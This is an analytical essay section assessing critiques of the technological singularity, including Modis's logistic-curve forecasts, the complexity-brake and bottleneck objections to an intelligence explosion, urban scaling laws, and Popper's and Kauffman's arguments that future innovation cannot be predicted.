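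In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) also gives a physical reason to expect a peak, using the example of cream in coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream sits on top and when it has mixed completely, but hard to describe in between, when it is full of swirls. Disorder rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis thinks complexity in the human world will follow the same pattern. But the cup is a closed system and, as he acknowledges, the world of his milestones is an open one. Even if complexity must eventually peak, the analogy doesn't show when, and only the milestones suggest that it is peaking now.

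### Five missing milestones and one early one

According to Modis, the runaway trend implied five new milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and nobody had seen any of them. (Earlier, in his update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he had counted three missing by 2020.) The logistic curve put the next two at around 2033 and 2078. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in fields such as AI, robotics and bioengineering, and the 2078 one teleportation or the creation of life. He also noted that the two milestones matched the two future events at the end of Boyer's list, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear.

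The missing milestones are good evidence against the curve he rejected, which reaches a strict singularity around 2022. But Kurzweil's date was 2045, and ordinary exponential growth or a slower acceleration would not have produced five world-changing events in those years either.

The claim that nothing had happened also dates from 2022, when the paper first appeared. A year later, Modis (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, counted AI as a milestone, which allows one real test of the two curves. The runaway curve's date of 2009 was 14 years too early and the logistic curve's date of 2033 was 10 years too late, so the logistic was only slightly closer.

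Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, refitted the bell curve to 14 milestones of human history, from the domestication of fire to AI, and again found it at its maximum. The refitted curve puts the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. Adding AI reduced the shortest possible gap between milestones from about 38 years to about 27 and moved the peak, calculated by his 2002 method, from 1990 to around 2015. If each new milestone moves the peak later like this, the fit cannot establish that change is about to slow. The 28 years between the Internet and AI are the shortest gap in the series, which is also what we would expect if change were still accelerating.

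If AI had arrived in 2033, the Internet's complexity score would have been about a quarter lower, even though the Internet itself would have been the same. Modis accepts that AI's early arrival raised the Internet's score. The scores therefore measure only how often milestones come, so they depend on which events are counted as milestones.

### Who chooses the milestones

Recent milestones determine whether the curve bends, and in the 2002 study they depended heavily on Modis's judgement. Only Boyer and Modis himself answered the question of which 25 milestones mattered most, and Modis had to supply the dates for Boyer's list. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Sagan's reached into the twentieth century, and it put all of modern science and technology into a single entry. Modis added his own list partly to make up for this. By his account, the two curves fit the data about equally well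 except at the latest point, and in 2002 he had arbitrarily assigned the error on points from the last hundred years.

For the newer study, Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only four scientists contributed, two of them laureates, and each suggested one or two additions. The main lists were Sagan's, Boyer's, one that Modis made with a colleague, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that he checked and edited, so the sources were hardly an independent panel.

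Another problem is that the buckets get shorter towards the present and each yields one milestone, so the milestones will cluster towards the present almost regardless of what the events are. Modis says he chose the bucket sizes to match clusters he could already see in the data, but century-long buckets would have produced a different list.

Recent events are also easier to notice. Someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook among his milestones because it was "just as important as the Internet". He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. He admitted that fading memory alone could explain why milestones seem to cluster near the present, so there might be no acceleration at all.

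Modis later gave two answers to his own doubt. He argued that the very greatest events, such as the domestication of fire, should be remembered however old they are, and that the shape of his curve depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything that important. These answers reasonably address the problem of forgetting old events, but not the opposite error of overrating new ones. Six milestones also provide only five gaps from which to locate a peak.

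A different choice of events can even reverse the trend. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann compared his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics. Born in 1956, he had mainly seen the growth of computing, and he concluded that progress had slowed. One reader replied with a long list of changes since about 1957, from pacemakers to satellite navigation. Nordmann's best evidence is that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in his grandmother's time, a measurement that does not depend on which events are chosen. The selection problem weakens Kurzweil's case as much as Modis's, because both rely on the same milestones.

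### The forecasts of 2012

A good fit to a logistic curve proves little. Modis (2007) recalls suggesting to Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of the method, that anything that grows will fit a logistic. Marchetti agreed, saying that "anything that begins and ends an existence" will. Modis replied that establishing a natural law takes more than that. Forecasts are a better test, and Modis's 2012 chapter made several that people can now check.

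A logistic curve fitted the history of US economic output about three times better than an exponential, and Modis predicted that growth would progressively slow from 2013. That slowdown has not come. After inflation, the US economy grew by about 1.8 per cent a year from 2000 to 2012 and by about 2.4 per cent a year from 2012 to 2024. But growth is still slower than in the decades after the Second World War, so he was right that a single exponential describes the long record badly.

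On Moore's law, he expected transistor counts to rise by less than a factor of 8 before reaching a ceiling in the late 2020s. He took Intel's 2012 Poulson processor as evidence for the S-curve. It had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because Apple's chip includes a graphics processor, but it is hard to see a ceiling in these numbers.

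The internet forecast failed most clearly. Modis wrote that use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of the population, and that outside the US and the European Union it would rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years. By 2022 about nine in ten Americans were online, as were more than 60 per cent of people in the rest of the world. He had allowed for later growth in Africa, China and India, but only after a decade-long lull while those places built the infrastructure. Cheap smartphones let growth continue without that lull.

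The method has had successes. Using data up to 1988, Modis forecast that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 per cent of all US deaths, when others feared catastrophe, and the figures for the following years stayed close to his curve. An S-curve works well when something spreads through a limited population and the limit doesn't change. Internet use had such a limit too, since no more than 100 per cent of people can be connected, but Modis estimated it much too low.

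### New curves and the lulls between them

In a reply printed with Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil argues that these are mostly the wrong measurements. He agrees that the number of people doing anything must level off, but his own claim is about calculations per second per dollar, which had kept rising because new S-curves started before old ones ended. He estimates that the physics of computation allows a further improvement by a factor of trillions, about as much as computing had already achieved.

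He adds that hardware accounts for only part of the progress in computing. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly 1,000 in that speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

Modis had anticipated the point about successive curves. He says that small S-curves add up to a larger one, which also levels off, and that slow periods separate the small curves. In a regular series, the slow periods last about as long as the fast ones. He therefore expected a lull of around 20 years in chips and PC operating systems, with new growth starting from about 2030.

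Modis's own example of US oil supports his claim that there are lulls between growth curves. Cumulative production followed an S-curve closely, and annual production fell for most of the period between 1970 and 2008. Then hydraulic fracturing opened up shale deposits and started a new curve, and by 2018 annual production had passed its 1970 peak. In computing, however, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips each took over before the previous technology had stalled, and Kurzweil's data show no pause between them. So lulls do happen, but Modis has not shown that they have to happen every time one curve gives way to another.

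Pointing out that the larger curve also has a ceiling adds little to the objection. Kurzweil believes the ceiling is a trillion times higher than today's level. A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling already reached, so today's shortfall would be about one part in a trillion, too small to detect.

### How soon and how high

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander answered the modern version of Modis's argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another name for an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential ends, but points out that it need not end when someone analyses it. Forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and it kept going. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school projected the future course of METR's data on the length of tasks AI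 can do. Alexander ranks this forecast as the worst of these mistakes because the next model released did not fit the team's curve.

He proposes Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the current era of AI began in 2019, it has a median of seven more years left and a 22 per cent chance of lasting less than two. This rule is better than assuming that the trend has ended, but the answer depends on the starting date, and anyone who dates the trend from Kurzweil's first calculators would expect another century.

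The height a growth curve reaches matters as much as when it starts to level off. In a response printed with Modis's chapter, Vinge said the critical question was what level of computing and software would produce superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would reach it.

Even the limit that Modis proposes might allow a singularity in the loose sense. A logistic curve takes about 6.3 times its early doubling time to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. If AI capability, on some measure, were at 10 per cent of its ceiling and had been doubling every six months, it would rise ninefold in a little over three years. Whether people could still follow events would depend on what AI could do with the extra capability, which can't be inferred from the shape of the curve.

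Every exponential ends, but to show that this one will stop soon or at a low level, a critic has to identify the limit. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last type of engine, and an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for its successor.

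## The objection that complex systems slow their own growth

Some critics think that complex systems, such as brains, research communities and economies, limit their own growth. These systems have many parts that depend on one another, so they get harder to understand, coordinate and improve as they grow. The critics expect this added difficulty to cancel out the added power.

Critics who make this objection disagree about how much it rules out. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought in 2011 that a singularity was a long way off. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Toby Walsh, also an AI researcher, considers runaway growth improbable, although in 2016 he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that nobody has given good enough reasons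 to expect an explosion.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, engineers would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain by 2045.

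Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more neural variation they find, so each advance demands more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Their argument is about timing, since they accept in the extracts in *Existential risk from AI* that a singularity of Kurzweil's kind "might one day occur".

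Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied more usefully that scanning technology lets people simulate a system without understanding it. Nobody has yet simulated a human brain from a scan, but engineers have made a great deal of progress by building AI from scratch. The designers of today's language models trained large neural networks on large amounts of data and did not need a detailed theory of the brain, so the brake on neuroscience has not slowed AI much.

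The complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself, if each improvement takes more specialised knowledge than the last. But specialisation is partly a human problem. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants that research gets harder partly because a large stock of knowledge is difficult to maintain, and that AI systems are very good at maintaining one. In Jones's equation, the brake is a positive β, and it prevents runaway growth only if β is at least as large as λ, the gain from extra labour. Allen and Greaves's example of the brain doesn't show how large β is for AI.

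### Chollet's brain in a jar

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argues more generally that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together. He thinks believers in an explosion imagine intelligence as a brain in a jar, which engineers can improve without changing anything around it. He suggests that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and notes that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop normal human abilities. Even very clever people rarely achieve anything in proportion to their intelligence, so he concludes that their brains are not what limits them.

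On the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet gives the example of Einstein, whose genius met a big problem at the right time. Otherwise, Einstein might have remained a patent clerk. Chollet says that improving one part of such a system just makes another part the bottleneck.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, answers Chollet point by point. Its best objection is that the same argument would seem to prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and even the cleverest chimpanzee has not built a rocket. Human brains all have nearly the same design, so the small differences between people are weak evidence of how capable a different design could be.

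MIRI's other example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in three days to play the board game Go far better than any person, without learning from human games. This shows that a system may need very little of human culture. However, a computer can fully simulate Go from its rules, so the program could play millions of games against itself. An AI that studies proteins or economies will often have to wait for results from the real world. MIRI is right that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot, but the amount will vary by subject.

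### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and offers science as the closest existing example, since it produces better instruments and computers, which speed up science. Yet in his view, exponential growth in researchers and money has produced only linear progress. He cites work in which panels of experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The ratings were roughly flat over time in physics, biology and medicine.

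He attributes this partly to friction. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he compares science to a device moving through air, and mentions communication between researchers as one source of drag. That drag might get worse with size because the number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster than the number of researchers. Ten researchers make up 45 pairs, and a thousand make up almost half a million.

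The other part of the objection is that the important discoveries run out. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) illustrates this with a small model of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each assigned a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose from the remaining discoveries to maximize their impact. Over 100 simulated runs, the total impact of the first researcher's discoveries averaged 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, so exponentially growing effort yields linear progress.

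But those numbers don't fall by the same percentage each time, as they would in an exponential decline. The second researcher achieves 61 per cent less than the first, and the third only 21 per cent less than the second. If impacts and costs are spread evenly, as he assumes, the total impact of the first n researchers should be about 816√n. This formula gives individual impacts of 816, 338 and 259 for the first three, close to his results, and it holds until researchers have spent about a third of the effort needed to make every discovery. Under a square-root law, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the rate, so the model doesn't explain linear progress.

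Chollet then imagined an AI that does AI research and rewrites itself after each discovery. Each discovery speeds up the next, but he assumed that each is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Their total value is therefore finite, so the AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress falls towards zero. Under the square-root law, an AI whose research speed is proportional to its total knowledge would advance at a constant rate until the easier discoveries ran out. Neither version explodes, which supports his argument. He accepted that progress could look exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available.

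The historical evidence depends heavily on how progress is measured. MIRI points out that world economic output has grown exponentially, so people kept finding ways round the bottlenecks. Chollet could answer that output is not the same as understanding, and MIRI broadly agrees that recent science has advanced linearly. MIRI blames human bureaucracy for this and does not expect it to hold back a single AI system. The experts who rated discoveries may also have judged each one by the standards of its period, which would tend to keep the ratings flat however fast science was advancing.

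On friction, MIRI cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum. MIRI takes this as evidence that people combine their intelligence badly because speech is slow, and that machines with faster connections might do much better. That is plausible, but we can't infer from the match how much better machines would do.

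### Walsh's endless improvement with a finite total

An AI might also keep improving itself forever and still gain little overall. Ord defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include loops whose gains quickly fade, and Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the simplest example. Suppose each generation of AI improves by half as much as the last. The total gain then never exceeds twice the first gain, a possibility that Good's fourth step does not rule out. A system that starts at 100 and first gains 50 never gets beyond 200. If the first gain were 1,000, the limit would be 2,100, so a finite total can still be very large.

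Everything depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each is a fraction q of the one before, and q is below 1, the total is the first gain divided by 1 − q. Here is the result for several values, with a first gain of 1:

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Total after 10 rounds | Total after endless rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
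| 1.1 | 15.9 | no limit |

The total gain has a ceiling if each round's gain is 0.99 times the previous one, but not if the gains stay equal. After ten rounds, an observer would have trouble telling these cases apart. The total can grow without limit even if the gains shrink. If they run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, though after a million rounds it is only about 14.

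Intelligence could also grow without limit and still not explode. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers what happens if the ability to design machines grows only as the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T is then roughly T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. The center thinks this is plausible because chess shows similar diminishing returns. Good was therefore too confident in writing that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

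Chalmers replies that the gains may well grow. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10 per cent. As evidence he cites Alan Turing, who he thinks was only slightly better at design than the average person, but who helped to design the computer when the average person designed nothing important.

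Thorstad gives two good answers. Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his success is weak evidence about later rounds. And many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers, which suggests that design ability doesn't simply increase with intelligence. But Chalmers needs his claim to hold for only a limited number of rounds. At a steady 10 per cent gain per round, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 rounds. One example from the 1930s and 1940s cannot establish that the gains would last that long, and Walsh doesn't establish his assumption of halving either.

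Walsh thinks a stronger objection than diminishing returns is that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition by 2016, but those systems had not improved deep learning itself, and people still had to do that work. This description was fair at the time but is less accurate in 2026, now that AI has begun to take over parts of AI research.

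He also denies that speed is enough, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report Bostrom's reply that an AI might think a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. That reply works for an AI that already thinks at a human level, but not for one that, like the dog, lacks the ability the task requires.

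Finally, Walsh argues that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its complexity. He compares them to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He admits there is no reason to think human intelligence is near such a limit, but sees little reason to think the limit must be far above it. He also points out that no increase in computing power will solve every problem. But a machine only has to solve problems better than people do to overtake them, and some of the problems it can't solve will be impossible for people too.

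### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI could approach human intelligence, but he questions the growth that is supposed to follow. He defines an intelligence explosion as requiring sustained and accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers such growth so unusual that defenders of the idea need strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to think they lack it. He doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible.

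Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, not from who works on them.

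This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that progress will stay easy. It is weaker against the recent economic models, which already assume that ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad acknowledges. In those models, AI also keeps adding to the research workforce as it advances.

The argument from bottlenecks is easier to quantify. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the other tenth stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. In its reply to Chollet, MIRI guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but still had to run experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. By Thorstad's arithmetic, this would mean that about 2 per cent of the work could not be sped up. Even with that bottleneck, fifty years of progress would happen in a single year, which could easily be a singularity in the loose sense. If half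 the work could not be sped up, however, progress would be only about twice as fast.

Thorstad also points to physical constraints, noting that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits may well end one way of making chips, but they don't show how much different hardware or better software could still improve performance. The ultimate physical limits that Sandberg describes leave an enormous amount of room for improvement.

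Thorstad's most interesting reason is that intelligence may grow more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

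Whether growth looks linear or exponential again depends on the measure. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to suggest measures of intelligence that do show exponential growth, and METR's task lengths are now an obvious candidate. But computing power for AI has grown exponentially too, so even exponential growth in task length wouldn't show that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power.

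He is particularly effective against Bostrom, who writes the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. If effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives dI/dt proportional to I². He justifies this by imagining that steady effort had kept AI capacity doubling every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. But the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests that recalcitrance rose rather than fell, although a loop driven by AI labour doesn't need recalcitrance to fall.

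The demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable for the explosion Thorstad describes, in which machines end up as far above people as people are above mice. A loose singularity could require much less growth. Kremer's population data show that growth has accelerated before, so the possibility of accelerating growth is not in itself extraordinary.

### Cities that speed up as they grow

Chollet's friction comes from the number of people who have to deal with each other. In cities, the same kind of interaction seems to make people more productive. In 2007 the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West and their colleagues studied cities in the United States, Germany and China, and found a pattern that *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* summarises as:

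Y = Y₀N^b

N is a city's population, Y is the amount of something the city has or produces, and Y₀ is a constant at any given time. The exponent b is below 1 for roads and other infrastructure, so bigger cities need less per person. It is about 1 for household needs such as housing, and above 1 for the products of social interaction, such as income and patents. If b is 1.15, a city twice as large produces about 11 per cent more per person.

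As *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* explains, an animal's metabolism rises more slowly than its body size, so life runs more slowly in an elephant than in a mouse. Cities instead speed up as they grow, and people even walk faster in larger ones. The effect of city size is general enough that Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations*, object to ranking cities by output per person, because this mixes up the advantages of size with whatever is special about each city.

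To see what this implies for growth, suppose that a city spends its output in two ways. It maintains its present inhabitants, at a cost of R per person per year, and adds new ones at a cost of E each:

Y₀N^b = RN + E(dN/dt)

Rearranging this and dividing by N gives the percentage growth rate:

(dN/dt)/N = (Y₀/E)N^(b−1) − R/E

If b is below 1, the first term shrinks as N rises until upkeep uses all the resources and growth stops, which is how an animal reaches its adult size. If b is above 1, the first term keeps rising while upkeep per person stays the same, so a city that can meet its upkeep grows at an ever higher percentage rate. Once the city is large, upkeep hardly matters and the equation becomes dN/dt = kN^b, with k = Y₀/E. This is the growth law with p = b, and because b is above 1, N reaches infinity in finite time.

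No city can feed an infinite population, so resources would run short before the singular date. Growth would then stall or collapse unless an innovation, such as a new source of energy, changed k and started a new cycle. If g is the current growth rate, and we ignore upkeep, the time left until the singularity is 1/[(b−1)g]. With b = 1.15 and growth of 2 per cent a year, that is 333 years. An innovation can postpone the date only by lowering g, so starting a new cycle has to slow the city's growth for a while.

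Suppose that a reset comes each time the population has grown tenfold. By then growth has risen from 2 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. What happens next depends on how far the reset brings it down:

| Growth rate at the start of each cycle | Length of the first three cycles (years) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Resets have no effect | 97, 69, 49 | after 333 years |
| A fifth higher than in the last cycle | 97, 81, 68 | after 584 years |
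| Always back to 2% | 97, 97, 97 | never |

The claim that innovations must come ever faster fits the middle row. Each reset slows growth, but the city keeps part of the advantage of its larger size, so each cycle is shorter than the last. The resets only postpone the singularity, because infinitely many of them have to fit into 584 years, and people would eventually need a new industrial revolution every week. If every reset undid the whole acceleration, as in the bottom row, the cycles would stay the same length and long-run growth would be exponential. The scaling law alone doesn't determine which row is right.

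The measurements are also open to doubt. Most compare different cities at one date, but the growth equation describes how a single city changes as it grows. In Swedish data, *Scaling trajectories of cities* finds that average wages rise by 9.4 per cent when a city doubles in size over time, but are only 3.9 per cent higher in one city than in another half its size. Both figures put b above 1, though the result is not robust for places with fewer than 75,000 inhabitants. *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* uses detailed data from Sweden, Russia and the United States, and attributes 36 to 80 per cent of the effect to the extreme ends of the distribution within each city, so a typical resident may gain rather little from living in a bigger place.

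The weakest assumption is that cities turn extra output into extra people, because falling birth rates have broken that link. If AI workers restored it, and a larger population of AI systems behaved like a city, the urban result would matter a good deal. Adding more systems would achieve much less if they behaved like Kasparov's opponents.

### Growth that always ends somewhere

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes the broadest argument from complex systems. It observes that no recursive process in Earth's history has spiralled completely out of control, since the planet still exists in its current form, but accepts that AI could be the first exception. This evidence is partly a selection effect, because nobody would be around to report a process that had destroyed the planet. The argument also sets a high bar for "out of control", since photosynthesising bacteria don't meet it even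 though they filled the atmosphere with oxygen before reaching a limit.

MIRI uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that a process with limits can't be dangerous, and compares it to thinking that a supernova is safe because its heat is not infinite. The study of complex systems rules out endless growth on finite resources, but it doesn't show that growth must slow at every stage. The same general equation describes both an animal that stops growing and a city whose growth speeds up. Whether AI research is more like the animal or the city depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, which researchers have to measure.

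## The objection that new possibilities cannot be modelled in advance

Some critics doubt that any measurement made today can show where progress will lead, because progress keeps producing new things that affect what happens next. A model needs a list of variables, but on this view an open-ended process creates new ones as it goes. The objection applies to generative models of progress as well as to fitted curves, because both assume that the quantities that matter now will still matter later.

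### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws or trends that allow people to foretell its course, as Marx thought he could. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

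1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism therefore has a misguided aim, and it collapses.

McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

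Popper thought future knowledge was unpredictable because anyone who could anticipate tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, naimisha_forest gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of it and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this argument was not a logical proof, but said he had one elsewhere, meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. An outsider might still predict them, but a whole society has no outsider to do so.

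Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's key step is true only by definition. Suppose a professor tells students that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer. Popper's argument likewise doesn't show that future people will know things we don't. They almost certainly will, but we infer this by extrapolating from the past.

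### Forecasting a rate without its content

It may be possible to estimate how fast discoveries will come without knowing what they will be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied historical data on 53 technologies. They assumed that each technology's costs fall at its own steady average rate, with random deviations. They tested this by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened next. After adjusting for how far ahead each forecast was, they found that the errors for many technologies followed the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate the future cost of solar panels, and the estimate's likely error, without knowing how engineers will reduce that cost.

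This doesn't contradict Popper's logic, because someone can know that a cost will probably halve without knowing how to halve it. But another of his arguments does apply to rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished scientific laws, which hold universally, from trends, such as technical progress, which can change or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and human society is neither.

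Farmer and Lafond's result doesn't remove this difficulty. They tested a model with a constant average rate of progress, so their success supports forecasts of exponential progress but not of hyperbolic growth. If AI took over research from people, the conditions that produced past rates of progress would also change.

Popper did allow predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Users of the AI-labour model make this kind of prediction when they say that progress will accelerate if AI can do all the research and the returns ratio stays above 1. Popper's objection applies when someone leaves out the conditions and gives only a date.

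A forecast can also change what it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn about the faults he saw in capitalism and take steps to prevent a revolution. A widely believed forecast of a singularity could similarly lead governments to restrict AI research, or lead investors to fund more of it.

### The adjacent possible

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, thinks the problem is more fundamental than missing knowledge. He introduced the term "adjacent possible", which in chemistry means the kinds of molecule that do not yet exist but are, in his words, "one reaction step away from the actual". *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes this definition and explains that each possibility that is realised creates more. In technology, the adjacent possible consists of the inventions people could make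 from what they already have, and each new invention expands it.

In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) compare evolution with physics to argue that no law fixes evolution's course. A physicist starts with a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in. For a planet, these are its possible positions and momenta. Physical laws then determine a path through this space. Chaos may make the path impossible to predict, but the physicist still knows in advance what the possible states are.

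Biologists do not have a list of the relevant variables, because a part of an organism can acquire a new use and, according to Longo and his colleagues, no procedure can list all its possible uses. Biologists learn which features mattered only after natural selection has acted on them. Without the variables, they cannot write equations of motion for evolution. They also cannot list future niches, so they could not solve the equations even if they had them. Longo and his colleagues conclude that "no law entails the evolution of the biosphere". A new organism may make others possible by creating a niche for them, but it does not cause them. Longo and his colleagues call this relationship enablement.

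Graphics chips are a similar case in technology. Engineers designed them to draw images for video games, and researchers later found them very good at training neural networks. A model of the games industry in the 1990s would have had no variable for that use.

The argument is convincing against anyone who claims to list future inventions, but most growth models do not include such a list. Kremer's model of population growth, for example, contains only population and a general level of technology. This approach has a precedent in physics, where, as Longo and colleagues recount, early students of gases chose to measure pressure, volume and temperature and ignored the particles that gases are made of.

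Defenders of the objection could reply that physicists later justified this kind of averaging by assuming that, given unlimited time, particles explore all their possible states. Evolution explores hardly any of its possibilities. Even if every particle in the universe had been making proteins 200 amino acids long, as fast as physics allows, for 10^39 times the universe's lifetime, they would not have made every possible one. What exists therefore depends heavily on history. This is a good reason not to assume a stable average, but it doesn't rule one out. An aggregate law can be useful for centuries and still break when something new happens, as Kremer's did when birth rates fell.

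Some possibilities are also easier to foresee than others. Longo and his colleagues note that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved very similar eyes, so evolution is not simply random. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) finds something comparable in patents, which are labelled with codes for the technologies they involve. It treats the first patent to combine two codes as a newly realised possibility, and finds that the language people use about technologies shifts before such combinations appear. This is evidence that people can foresee part of the adjacent possible. However, both codes have to exist already, so the method provides little evidence about inventions that need a new category, which are the hardest to forecast.

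### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling minds

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith apply a similar argument to minds. In the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they still maintain that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run inside a computer. If they are right, Good's intelligence explosion cannot begin, because nobody will ever build the first ultraintelligent machine.

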